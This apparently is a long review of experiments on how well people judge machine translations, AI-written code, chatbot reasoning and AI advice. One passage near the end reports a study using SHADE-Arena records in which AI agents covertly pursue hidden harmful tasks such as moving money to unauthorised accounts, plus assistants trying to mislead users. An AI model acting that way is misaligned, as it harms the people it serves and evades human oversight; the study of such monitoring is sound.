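In the COVID-19 experiment, the most helpful aids were question-answer tables and backtranslation, which put the content of the Spanish translation into English so that people could compare it with the source. The tables cover a few facts at a time, while backtranslation covers the whole sentence. People who had either aid caught more bad translations and flagged fewer good ones, but they were still 16 to 18 percentage points more accurate on good translations than on bad ones. Written AI explanations almost eliminated that gap, but they didn't make people any better at recognising good translations.

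### How the four aids work

Ki and colleagues made the error highlights with xCOMET-XXL, a quality estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a human one. The model takes the source and the translation, picks out suspect words and rates each as minor, major or critical. Participants saw the Spanish with these words in colour, or a message that the AI had not detected any errors. For the "mild or moderate" sentence, they saw the same Spanish again with colours added. They weren't told what a coloured word meant or what should have been there instead.

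Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote the explanations. It was prompted to evaluate the translation in fewer than three sentences, but not to judge whether the translation was safe to share. For the example, it called the translation "mostly accurate" and criticized only "severa neumonía", since the English does not describe the pneumonia as severe. This is a real error, but the explanation left out the worse one, "críticos". An English speaker who trusted the explanation could reasonably have decided that the sentence was good enough.

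Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English. In this backtranslation, most cases are "mild or severe" and a significant portion develop "severe pneumonia", so anyone who compared it with the original English could find both errors. The backtranslation was slightly wrong, since "críticos" means "critical", not "severe". That did no harm here, but a backtranslation is a second machine translation and can have its own errors.

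The question-answer tables came from AskQE, a method that Ki and colleagues describe in these steps:

1. A language model breaks the source into short facts, for example that most cases in children are mild or moderate.
2. A second program discards any fact that contradicts the source. In the original tests, about three facts per sentence remained.
3. A language model uses the source and these facts to write questions that the source can answer.
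4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the language model answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the backtranslation.
5. A program compares the two answers. In the experiment, it coloured them orange if they matched and blue if they differed.

The table's questions for the example were what type of cases are reported in children and what complication a significant fraction of them develop. Severe cases and severe pneumonia appeared in the answers from the translation but not in those from the source.

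A table of questions and answers makes the search for an error much shorter. The average sentence had 2.65 questions, so a reader compared two or three pairs of short answers instead of looking for one wrong word among 30. However, the table does not show errors that none of the questions cover. Because the questions come from the source, the table is especially likely to miss information that the translation adds, unless that information changes one of the answers.

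AskQE can also reduce the answers to a score, the average similarity of the *N* pairs:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(answer from the source, answer from the backtranslation)

One choice for *D* is F1, which measures how many words two answers share, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Mild or moderate" and "mild or severe" share two of their three words, so their F1 is 0.67. "Pneumonia" and "severe pneumonia" also get 0.67. A sentence with these answers would score about midway between the average for misspellings (0.82) and the average for altered meanings (0.50), although a person can see at once that "moderate" and "severe" are different.

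On biomedical translations with real errors, a program that accepted or rejected each text by its AskQE score matched professional translators' judgments 75.8% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for other automatic measures. But a rule that rejected a text only if more than five answers differed matched them 74.2% of the time, and it must have accepted nearly everything, because the texts had 3.4 questions on average. The score is therefore less convincing than the question-answer table, which is better supported by evidence from people who used it.

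### What the aids changed

The next table compares the judgments people made using each aid to the unaided judgments of all 72 participants. The last column is an estimate from the bell-curve model.

| Aid | Good translations judged correctly | Bad translations judged correctly | d′ | c | Good ones flagged to catch 90% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% | 0.64 | 0.30 | 74% |
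| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 68% |
| AI explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% | 1.02 | 0.04 | 60% |
| Backtranslation | 80.5% | 62.2% | 1.17 | 0.27 | 54% |
| Question-answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% | 1.52 | 0.27 | 41% |

Each row with an aid is based on 18 people, and its two percentages have confidence intervals of five to seven points either way. People with tables were significantly more accurate overall than people with highlights or explanations, but not significantly more accurate than people with backtranslations.

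The comparison is slightly biased against backtranslation, because the group given the tables already performed best before seeing them. Changes within each group are more informative.

| Aid | Overall accuracy before | Overall accuracy after | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 5.4 | 9.1% | 0.27 |
| AI explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 5.9 | 9.3% | 0.34 |
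| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 11.3 | 18.7% | 0.65 |
| Question-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 10.6 | 16.1% | 0.65 |

The gains of 9.3%, 18.7% and 16.1% that Ki and colleagues report are relative to each group's starting accuracy, so they look larger than the gains in percentage points. But their average gain of 8.32% for all four aids is in percentage points. By either measure, tables and backtranslation helped about equally. The table also gives reason to doubt the study's sharp distinction between highlights, which did not significantly improve accuracy, and explanations, which did, because their gains differed by half a percentage point.

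People often ignored the highlights. Of the bad translations they had first accepted, they flagged 31% after seeing highlights, compared with 42% after a backtranslation, 47% after a table and 53% after an explanation. One participant said it was useless to mark a word as wrong without giving its meaning.

Explanations were the most persuasive aid, whether they led people to right or wrong answers. After reading one, people also flagged 24% of the good translations they had correctly accepted before, compared with 15% for highlights, 12% for tables and 8% for backtranslations. These mistakes underlie the study's conclusion that explanations increase over-reliance, which it defines as switching from a right answer to a wrong one. People did so in 13.3% of cases with explanations and in 7% to 8% with backtranslations or tables. But 31 of the 48 such switches in the explanation group were false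 alarms about good translations. In those cases, people relied too much on the explanation and therefore, in this report's terms, too little on the translation.

### Did explanations remove the acceptance bias?

With explanations, c fell from 0.27 to 0.04, so people seem to have stopped leaning towards acceptance and may well have become more suspicious. The example explanation suggests why, since it included criticism even though it described the translation as mostly accurate. If a model's explanations include criticism of most translations, readers have a reason to flag most of them.

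However, c may have fallen because errors became easier to see, since the detection rate rose from 53% to 68% while the false-alarm rate barely moved, from 27% to 29%. The people who had tables or backtranslations kept a c of about 0.27 because they judged both good and bad translations more accurately. Their false-alarm rates fell by 7 and 11 points. It would be odd to count this improvement against the aids, even though it left the gap in accuracy between good and bad translations in place.

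The choice of model also affects how the aids rank. Under the all-or-nothing model, in which a reader either notices an error or has no evidence of it, people noticed the error in 63% of bad translations with tables, 55% with explanations, 53% with backtranslations and 40% with highlights. Tables still rank first, but explanations and backtranslations swap places.

### Aids that were right half the time

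Ki and colleagues wanted differences in people's accuracy to come from the form of the aid, so they chose sentences for which each aid would point to the right decision about half the time. By their count, the highlights did so for 9 of the 20 sentences, the explanations for 10, the backtranslations for 11 and the tables for 9. Someone who simply did what an aid implied would have scored about 50%. The participants scored between 65% and 77%, so they must have combined the aid with their own judgment or used details in it beyond the decision it implied.

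None of the aids included a recommendation, so the researchers had to infer one from each. A major or critical highlight counted as "needs review". For the explanations, they asked Llama whether the translation was safe to share. For the backtranslations, they used quality estimation to score the English as a translation of the Spanish, and a high score counted as "safe". This is a strange measure of what the aid conveys, because a bad Spanish sentence that is accurately translated back into English will score high even though the English reader can see what is wrong.

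So equal error rates probably did not make the aids equally good. Someone who knows no Spanish can do little more than believe or disbelieve a highlight, and the same is largely true of an explanation. With a backtranslation, the person can reach a better verdict than the one the researchers inferred. The experiment shows that people cope better with imperfect aids when they can check the content themselves. It doesn't follow that explanations must be worse than backtranslations, because Llama 3.3 is well behind today's best models, and one of those would probably have caught "críticos".

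People's opinions of the aids were a poor guide to how well the aids worked. Participants gave explanations, backtranslations and tables the same average helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5, although participants' accuracy with them ranged from 69% to 77%. Only highlights got a lower rating, 3.83, and people also found them the most tiring to use.

### How backtranslation hides or invents an error

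A backtranslation goes through two translations, but the reader sees only the end result, so the second translation can hide errors in the first or add new ones. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives examples of both from free online systems of the time. One system translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as the meaningless "melharuco para o tat", then back into English as a perfect "tit for tat", so a reader would have accepted a useless translation. "Select this link to look at our home page" became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", so a reader would have flagged a good translation. Hidden errors lower the detection rate and added errors raise the false-alarm rate, so both reduce d′.

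Somers also ran four texts through five systems. On BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a reference text, the quality of the forward translation had almost no correlation with that of the round trip (−0.04). On another measure of shared words, the correlation was 0.61. Somers explains that when these systems failed to analyse a sentence, they translated it word for word, and translating it back the same way easily recovered the original. Both measures give credit for matching words even in nonsense, so human judges might have found a stronger correlation.

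Modern systems seldom translate word for word, but their backtranslations can hide errors in another way. They are good at producing likely English, so they may turn a bad translation back into the sentence the writer started with. Ki and colleagues expected this to be rare with a high-quality system. They reasoned that, at worst, a backtranslation would add new errors and make people too cautious.

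In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) found a setting where that expectation fails. The study used farm machinery manuals, in which one wrong word can injure someone. Oksanen planted errors in translations of two manuals into as many as 24 languages. Some errors changed a number, so that a service interval of 30 hours became 300, and others removed "not" or weakened "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the texts back into English, before and after it was trained on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer.

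The training improved the model's scores for translation quality, but its output also hid many errors that had been visible in the untrained version's output. The effect was largest for errors that weakened an obligation. This is probably because manufacturers reuse text. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model had often been trained on the correct English and could reproduce it even when the translation was wrong. A general system such as Google Translate should be less prone to this, but its training data may also contain many copies of standard health warnings and legal clauses.

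Oksanen trained a second copy of the model to compare the English directly with the translation and report differences. This copy found most of the planted errors, but did poorly on changed units and on kinds of number changes absent from its training data. On real Finnish translations, most of its alerts were false. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught number and unit errors, but also flagged harmless rewording.

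Despite these faults, backtranslation can help find errors even when no person reads it. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested it as a way to choose which English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, a human should review. A program translated 3,000 of them back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording was lost. Reviewing the worst-ranked 20% would have caught 67% of the major errors, compared with about 20% for a random sample of the same size. But a ranking that used no backtranslation caught slightly more errors, and mostly the same ones. The researchers had also filled the sample with risky passages, so these rates would not hold for ordinary text.

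### Physicians and discharge instructions

An aid can improve decisions on average and still leave the most dangerous errors undetected. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. They first judged every sentence unaided. Then 35 saw backtranslations, and 30 saw ratings from quality estimation software, which classed each translation as consistent with the source, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

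The labels raised average confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale from −100 to 100. Backtranslations barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6. But physicians caught more of the harmful translations with backtranslations than with labels. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to be at least moderately harmful, and the study gives detection rates for six of these. On average, physicians with backtranslations rejected these six 87% of the time, compared with 46% for physicians with labels. For a sentence about how often to take two antibiotics, the rates were 94% and 53%.

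The labels explain much of this. Of the nine harmful translations, two had the best label, five had the middle one and two had the worst. A physician can't tell from the label "most of the meaning" whether the missing part is the dose. A backtranslation shows which part changed, and physicians can then use their medical knowledge to decide whether the change matters.

Some of the advantage could also come from greater suspicion. Physicians with backtranslations did better on inadequate translations, while those with labels did better on adequate ones. Backtranslation would produce this pattern if it led physicians to reject more translations of both kinds, which would also explain why it did not improve the overall score. In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, backtranslation improved judgments of both good and bad translations. Backtranslations from Chinese may be rougher than those from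 Spanish, which would make good translations look bad. The published results don't include false-alarm rates, so readers can't calculate d′ from them.

The physicians had less confidence in the aid that caught the harmful errors. They rated their confidence in using Google's translations and backtranslations in clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the quality labels.

### Confidence without better translations

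Backtranslation can also reassure people without improving what they send. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to make a request to a hotel. They typed in English, saw a machine translation and could reword their English until they were satisfied. Depending on the form, they also had a backtranslation, highlights on English words the software had probably mistranslated, suggested paraphrases, some combination of these, or no aid.

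Having a backtranslation raised people's confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers of Czech and Estonian rated the final translations only slightly higher with a backtranslation than without one, and the difference was not significant. Confidence was only weakly correlated with quality (0.14).

Rewording often solved one problem and created another. One person wrote about teaching a son English, and the Czech translation used the word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the error. Another person changed "has expired" to "is out of date" and got a worse translation. When people had only backtranslation to guide them, rewording made the Czech or Estonian translation match the text they typed more closely, but that text drifted away from the message they were supposed to send.

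This result conflicts less with the Spanish experiment than it seems to, because the translations already averaged about 4.2 out of 5, which left few serious errors to find, and participants had to repair bad translations instead of just flagging them. Some of their added confidence may have been justified. But the low correlation means that a writer's confidence after reading a backtranslation gives the recipient little extra reason to trust the message.

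The other aids did no better. Paraphrases raised confidence somewhat and may have made the translations slightly worse. The highlights did not help, and the software that chose them was poor at finding wrong words.

### Highlights for bilingual readers

Highlights are more useful to people who can read the marked text. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) developed highlights that mark a phrase in the source together with its counterpart in the translation. Their program matches words and phrases across the two languages, deletes one matched pair at a time and uses a model to score how closely the remaining texts agree in meaning. If the score rises sharply, the deleted pair was probably where the meanings differed, so the program highlights it. The program favours short phrases and repeats the process until no deletion raises the score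 or the remaining texts agree. In the COVID-19 sentence, deleting "moderate" and "críticos" together should raise the score, because the rest of that clause agrees.

Briakou and colleagues tested these highlights with 40 people who knew Portuguese and English. Of the 50 translations, 30 had no critical error, 10 had errors such as invented or untranslated text, and 10 had a small change that reversed the meaning, such as "harms" for "benefits". Without highlights, people found the reversed meanings harder to catch than the other errors and often missed them entirely. People with highlights caught significantly more of them. How often people were right when they flagged an error did not change significantly, so the highlights probably did more than make them suspicious.

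However, some participants noticed many false highlights, and some worried that relying on the highlights would make them overlook errors in unmarked text. People in the French speech experiment did follow highlights too closely.

### A second translation

Someone who reads only the target language, such as an English speaker with a Persian text, can't use a backtranslation, because it would be in Persian. A second translation from another system may help. Two systems with different training data are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a reader who sees their translations disagree has reason to suspect an error.

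*Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025) tested this with 26 American intelligence analysts. The analysts read machine translations of Persian comments on news articles and decided which ones were relevant enough to send to a human translator. Twelve saw one modern translation of each comment and 14 saw two. For half the tasks, everyone also saw a translation from an older, rule-based system, which reads badly but ties every word to a word in the source. Where a Persian word is ambiguous, the system prints the alternatives side by side, such as "who/when".

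Adding the second modern translation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.26. An analyst who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would then be right about 87% of the time. Adding the rule-based translation instead would raise the figure to about 82%, and adding both would raise it to 84%, no better than the second modern translation alone. The rule-based translation helped analysts identify whom or what a comment was about. Neither translation significantly helped them judge whether the comment was favourable, which takes a fuller understanding of the text.

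Analysts were more confident with the second translation, but those who were confident were still right more often than those who were unsure. This is a better outcome than in the Czech and Estonian experiment, where confidence was a poor indicator of quality.

However, the test material favoured the aid, because the researchers deliberately included comments with a misleading main translation and an adequate second or rule-based one. The benefit would probably be smaller with a random selection. The study doesn't show whether a second translation narrows the gap in analysts' accuracy between good and bad translations. Analysts with only one translation judged opinions correctly in 72.5% of comments with a good translation and 67.7% of those with a bad one, but Martindale and Carpuat do not give the same breakdown for analysts who had two.

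### Marking doubtful words in the source

Highlights on the Spanish were little use to English speakers, so an obvious improvement is to highlight the English instead. Sible and Chiang (2025), in *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages*, built a web application that does this for translation from English into German. A translation model represents each word as a list of numbers. The method measures how much the probability of the German output would change if those numbers changed slightly:

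*U*(word *i*) = Σₖ |∂P(translation | source) / ∂*x*ᵢₖ|

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the *k*th number for word *i*. A large *U* means that the translation is sensitive to how the model represents that word, which suggests that the model's output for the word is uncertain. The application highlights such words and offers replacements. In one example, the system mistranslated "blooming" in a sentence about cherry blossoms, using a German verb where it needed a noun. The application highlighted "blooming" and suggested "blossoming" and "flowering", either of which would have fixed the translation.

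The highlights are not yet accurate enough to rely on. Sible and Chiang used GPT-4o to identify the mistranslated words and compared them with the highlighted ones. Their method reached an F1 of 0.19, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 for two older methods. If it produced as many false alarms as missed errors, about four in five highlights would be wrong and about four in five mistranslated words would have no highlight. Sible and Chiang did not test the application with users. Like the people filling in Czech forms, users who replaced a word would still be unable to read the new translation.

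## Does the same gap appear with other AI outputs?

People misjudge other AI outputs in much the same way. In a 2026 experiment, programmers correctly judged 74% of the sound pieces of AI-written code and 49% of the faulty ones, almost exactly the same rates as English speakers who checked Spanish translations. The gap was even wider among people who checked a chatbot's reasoning. Experiments on AI advice give similar results that are harder to interpret, but two of them seem to show the opposite pattern.

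### Judging an output and taking advice

In the COVID-19 experiment, people judged the output directly by deciding whether a finished translation was safe to share. In much of the research on other AI outputs, people instead answer a question themselves, such as how suspicious an X-ray looks, while they can see an AI system's answer. The researchers then score the person's own answer.

When people judge an output directly, they can only accept it or flag it, so their scores on right and wrong outputs are enough to calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c). When people are given advice and then answer a question themselves, these scores aren't enough, because people may already know the answer and be right without weighing the advice, or they may reject wrong advice and then make a different mistake. For example, someone who is told that the capital of Australia is Sydney and answers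 "Melbourne" has spotted the error but is still marked wrong.

A small calculation shows how this can produce a gap. Suppose people follow advice with probability *a*, whatever its quality, and otherwise rely on their own knowledge, which is right with probability *u*. Then

accuracy when the advice is right = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

accuracy when the advice is wrong = (1 − *a*) × *u*.

If people follow half of the advice without considering whether it is good, and know 60% of the answers themselves, they score 80% when the advice is right and 30% when it is wrong. The 50-point gap equals *a*, the share of advice they follow.

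People can be much more accurate when an AI's answer is right than when it is wrong, yet still be worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a language model's answer without sources or an explanation were right 67.2% of the time when the model was right and 21.8% of the time when it was wrong. But they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and only 67.2% of the right ones. They were also faster and more confident with the wrong answers. The researchers warn that the result probably reflects their deliberate choice of questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. On such questions, a wrong answer is often the one that people would have given anyway.

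### Reviewing AI-written code

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the translation experiment. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and stops the program with an error if it isn't. The 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, each saw short Python functions with English descriptions. Assuming that each function worked, they decided whether an assertion described its behaviour correctly.

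One function takes two lists of numbers and returns the numbers they share, in order and without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it compares the result with its own list of shared numbers, but that list keeps any repeats from the first list. If a shared number appears twice in the first list, the assertion fails on a correct result. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion flagged it, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

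| | Translations (Ki and colleagues) | Code assertions (Kaufman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs judged correctly | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Bad outputs judged correctly | 50.9% | 49.0% |
| d′ | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| c | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The close match is surely a coincidence, given how different the tasks were. But the code experiment avoids several weaknesses of the translation experiment. It used 52 assertions instead of 20 sentences, and the statistical analysis allowed for differences in their difficulty. Its labels also leave less room for disagreement than "safe to share", because an assertion is incorrect if it rejects at least one valid result. The errors were not planted but made by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Both models are old, though, and current ones probably make fewer and subtler mistakes.

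The programmers, unlike the English speakers, could read everything in front of them, so a lack of visible evidence can't be the only cause of the gap. They had to search through the logic to find the error, much as a bilingual checker has to search a translation for one wrong word.

Kaufman and colleagues also published results for the three functions with the largest differences in accuracy between the correct and incorrect assertion and the two with the smallest. The next table shows the share of programmers who flagged each assertion, calculated from those results.

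| Function | Incorrect assertion flagged | Correct assertion flagged |
|---|---|---|
| `common` (the shared numbers) | 10% | 8% |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% |

On the first three functions, programmers could hardly tell the correct assertion from the incorrect one. They accepted most of both for two functions and rejected most of both for `match_parens`, where the gap in accuracy was reversed. These are extreme cases, and only about 14 people on average judged each assertion, but they show that the tendency to accept or reject can depend on the material as well as on the person. The average c of 0.33 covers some assertions that looked right to most people and others that looked wrong to most people. The same could easily be true of the twenty Spanish sentences.

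Programmers rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. They spent an average of 123 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. For correct assertions, the time hardly differed between right and wrong judgments. Careful reading may have helped people find the errors, but some of the extra time probably came after they became suspicious, since ten other programmers who thought aloud during the task often worked through an example to confirm a doubt they already had.

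Those ten programmers commonly compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works well for finding a missing requirement, but less well when every expected element is present and the logic connecting them is wrong, as with the repeated numbers. The strategy resembles partial matching in the Moses illusion, in which people accept a sentence because most of it fits.

Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether comments in plain English would help, and found the gap incidentally. Each assertion had either no comment or one that restated it exactly, left something out, added something, or did both. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate when the comment left something out than when it was exact, and more confident than when there was no comment (4.25 against 3.99).

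Backtranslation helped, but even exact comments on the code didn't. A backtranslation gives English speakers information they could not get from the Spanish, while programmers can already read the code. They had to work out whether its logic was right, which a restatement of the code doesn't show.

The researchers also found no sign that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions made people more accurate. In translation, by contrast, knowing the source language clearly helps. But everyone in the experiment could read Python, so the comparison is more like one among bilinguals than one between bilinguals and monolinguals.

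Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI-generated work, or that showing a statement to be wrong may be harder than confirming a right one. They had no human-written assertions for comparison. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. Labelling the change as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. This favours the second explanation, although a label may be too weak to change how people feel about AI.

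### Checking a chatbot's reasoning

Most readers can miss an error even when it is clearly visible. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 working adults 15 critical-thinking test questions, each with an answer from GPT-5. A typical question asks whether a statement about free speech depends on a certain assumption, and the answer gives the reasoning, then a yes or a no. In seven of the 15 answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so a sound analysis was followed by the wrong conclusion. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct.

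| Length of the answer | Correct answers accepted | Flawed answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 25% |
| Medium | 81% | 54% |
| Long | 80% | 31% |

The researchers estimated with a statistical model that participants flagged the short flawed answers slightly less often than the short correct ones, so participants showed no ability to find the error in short answers. Some noticed the contradiction, and one wrote that there was "a switch at the end". The researchers report that others trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion without comparing the two.

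Friedman and colleagues see medium length as a possible "sweet spot", but the evidence is thin. Each of the three lengths had only two or three of the seven flawed answers, and the questions differed as well as the lengths. The gap appears at every length. Part of it may come from the test questions, which are of a kind people often get wrong on their own. Someone whose own answer matched the altered conclusion had no reason to object to it. The experiment did not include a group that answered the questions without AI, which would have shown how often this happened.

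People may also miss bad behaviour by AI systems working on their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether records of AI systems at work showed suspicious behaviour. One set came from SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and also tries to complete a hidden harmful one, such as moving money to an unauthorised account. The agent had completed both tasks in about two-thirds of the records. Individual participants judged 43.8% of the records correctly, far fewer than if they had called every record suspicious.

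Xu and colleagues do not report results separately for the sabotaged records and the others, but the overall figure limits what the two rates could be. If people flagged sabotaged records at least as often as the others, and the tested records had the same mix as the whole set, then people flagged at most about 32% of the sabotaged records and accepted at least 68% of the others, a gap of at least 36 points. The labels are imperfect because an agent that tried the hidden task and failed counted as innocent, though a careful reader might reasonably have flagged it. People did much better on two other sets, in which AI assistants tried to manipulate or mislead a user, at 78% and 73%.

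### What happens when people take advice

Xu and colleagues also ran an advice experiment with questions on general and scientific knowledge, long stories, puzzles and the suspicious behaviour just described. They used 122 questions from those where the adviser, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Some people answered alone, while others saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

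| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People shown the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Gain in points | 17.4 | 5.3 (not significant) |

With the model's advice, people were 36 points more accurate on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong. Even without advice, the gap was 24 points, because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. The advice accounts for only the remaining 12 points.

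Xu and colleagues take the difference between the gains as evidence of over-reliance. One gain is significant and the other is not, but this does not show that the two differ. Based on a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 26 points. Some difference would also be expected because copying a suggestion helps only if it is right. Wrong advice did not lower people's accuracy on average, perhaps because their accuracy on these questions was already low without it.

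How often people took the advice is better evidence of whether they could tell good advice from bad. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent but still took most of the bad advice. When they took it, they were right 22% of the time, presumably because one of the two suggestions was correct even though the model's main answer wasn't. Even when they rejected the suggestions on these questions, they were right only 28.9% of the time.

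A third group worked on questions that the model had split into smaller parts. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, whether the model was right or wrong. This removed the asymmetry, but only because the method helped in neither case.

The best-known medical example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale while seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

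| Readers | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was correct, so accuracy on those mammograms alone shows little about who could recognise good advice. Inexperienced readers departed from about 20% of the correct suggestions and gave the right rating against about 20% of the wrong ones. They could have produced these figures by following four in five suggestions regardless of quality. Very experienced readers overruled at least 45.5% of the wrong suggestions but only 17.7% of the right ones, which implies a d′ of at least 0.8. The 45.5% is a minimum because it excludes readers who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating. Experience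 therefore made readers better at telling right from wrong advice, not just more suspicious.

The radiologists may have come to expect good advice because the first ten suggestions were correct. Research described in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* gives less support to this explanation, since physicians were more likely to accept correct suggested diagnoses than to reject incorrect ones, whichever kind came first. The mammogram experiment did not compare radiologists who had seen a run of good suggestions with those who had not, so it can't show whether the early suggestions had this effect.

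### Quiz teams with answers of their own

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found that teams of experienced quiz players failed to use correct AI advice more often than they were misled by wrong advice. The 23 players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. For each part of a bonus question, the team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw the answers of two AI teammates, with explanations and confidence scores, and gave a final answer.

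The teams' answers were right 42.8% of the time at first and 81.7% of the time after they collaborated with the AIs. When a team was wrong at first and at least one AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, it switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time.

These two rates average over very different situations, as the researchers' own breakdown shows.

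| Situation | Missed correct advice | Misled by wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |
| Team was confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
| Team was unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| An AI gave the same answer as the team | 64.5% of 31 | 0.5% of 604 |
| Neither AI gave the team's answer | 2.0% of 967 | 12.9% of 62 |

Teams rarely abandoned a right answer, largely because at least one AI had given the same answer in 604 of the 666 cases. In the other 62, both AI answers differed from the team's, and wrong advice misled the team 12.9% of the time. When neither AI gave the same wrong answer as the team, teams missed correct advice only 2.0% of the time. So when the AI answers clearly conflicted with their own, teams were more likely to err by following wrong advice than by missing correct advice, as people are in most other experiments.

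More than half of the missed opportunities came from just 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. The team kept its wrong answer in 20 of these cases. Whether this counts as relying too little on AI is debatable, because the team was also agreeing with an AI that was wrong.

The team's confidence also matters. Confident teams tended to hold on to wrong answers, missing correct advice 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Confident teams hardly ever gave up right answers because of wrong advice, but unsure teams were misled in three of 34 cases. Three cases are far too few for a precise rate, while the missed-advice figures rest on much larger numbers.

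Neither rate includes teams that had no right answer of their own and adopted a wrong one from an AI. Teams had no answer or little confidence in 50.7% of all cases and then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, which suggests that unsure teams adopted a wrong AI answer in about one in eight of all decisions. When people judge an output directly, every such decision counts as a miss. In the quiz, guessing was sensible because it might earn ten points and the team could not send the question to an expert, unlike someone who can ask for a bilingual review of a translation.

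Quiz questions also suit this kind of checking because people can often recognise the name of a film or composer they couldn't recall, and then see how each clue fits. The players improved with practice, too. When the AI answers disagreed and the team had no answer of its own, the share of correct choices rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

### Accusations of lying

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports another apparent reversal. In the study, 373 people judged whether short accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. Next to each account, they saw a verdict that supposedly came from a lie-detection system. The researchers told one group that the system was right 89% of the time and the other that it was right 54% of the time, and the verdicts' actual accuracy matched these rates.

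The system rated each account on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people gave their own judgment on the same scale. When the system had classified an account as a lie, people's ratings were on average 19.4 points closer to "true" than the system's. When it had classified an account as true, their ratings were only 5.3 points closer to "lie". The system's ratings averaged roughly 25 points from the middle, so people's own ratings must have averaged about +20 after a verdict of "true", close to the system's, but only about −6 after a verdict of "lie".

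Loconte and colleagues also found that people's ratings were further from the system's confident accusations than from its hesitant ones, and they suggest that high confidence made people sceptical. The scale could explain this more simply. Someone who ignored the system and always chose 0 would be five points away from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 45 points away from a confident one of −45. If people also tended to rate accounts as true, their ratings would be especially far from confident accusations. The results fit a general tendency to believe the speaker at least as well as they fit scepticism about confident verdicts.

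People who used the accurate system would have done better to copy its ratings than to depart from them. When a true account and a false one were paired at random, the system scored the true one higher 90% of the time, while people who used it did so 76% of the time. With the inaccurate system, people scored the true account higher 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the system's own 54%.

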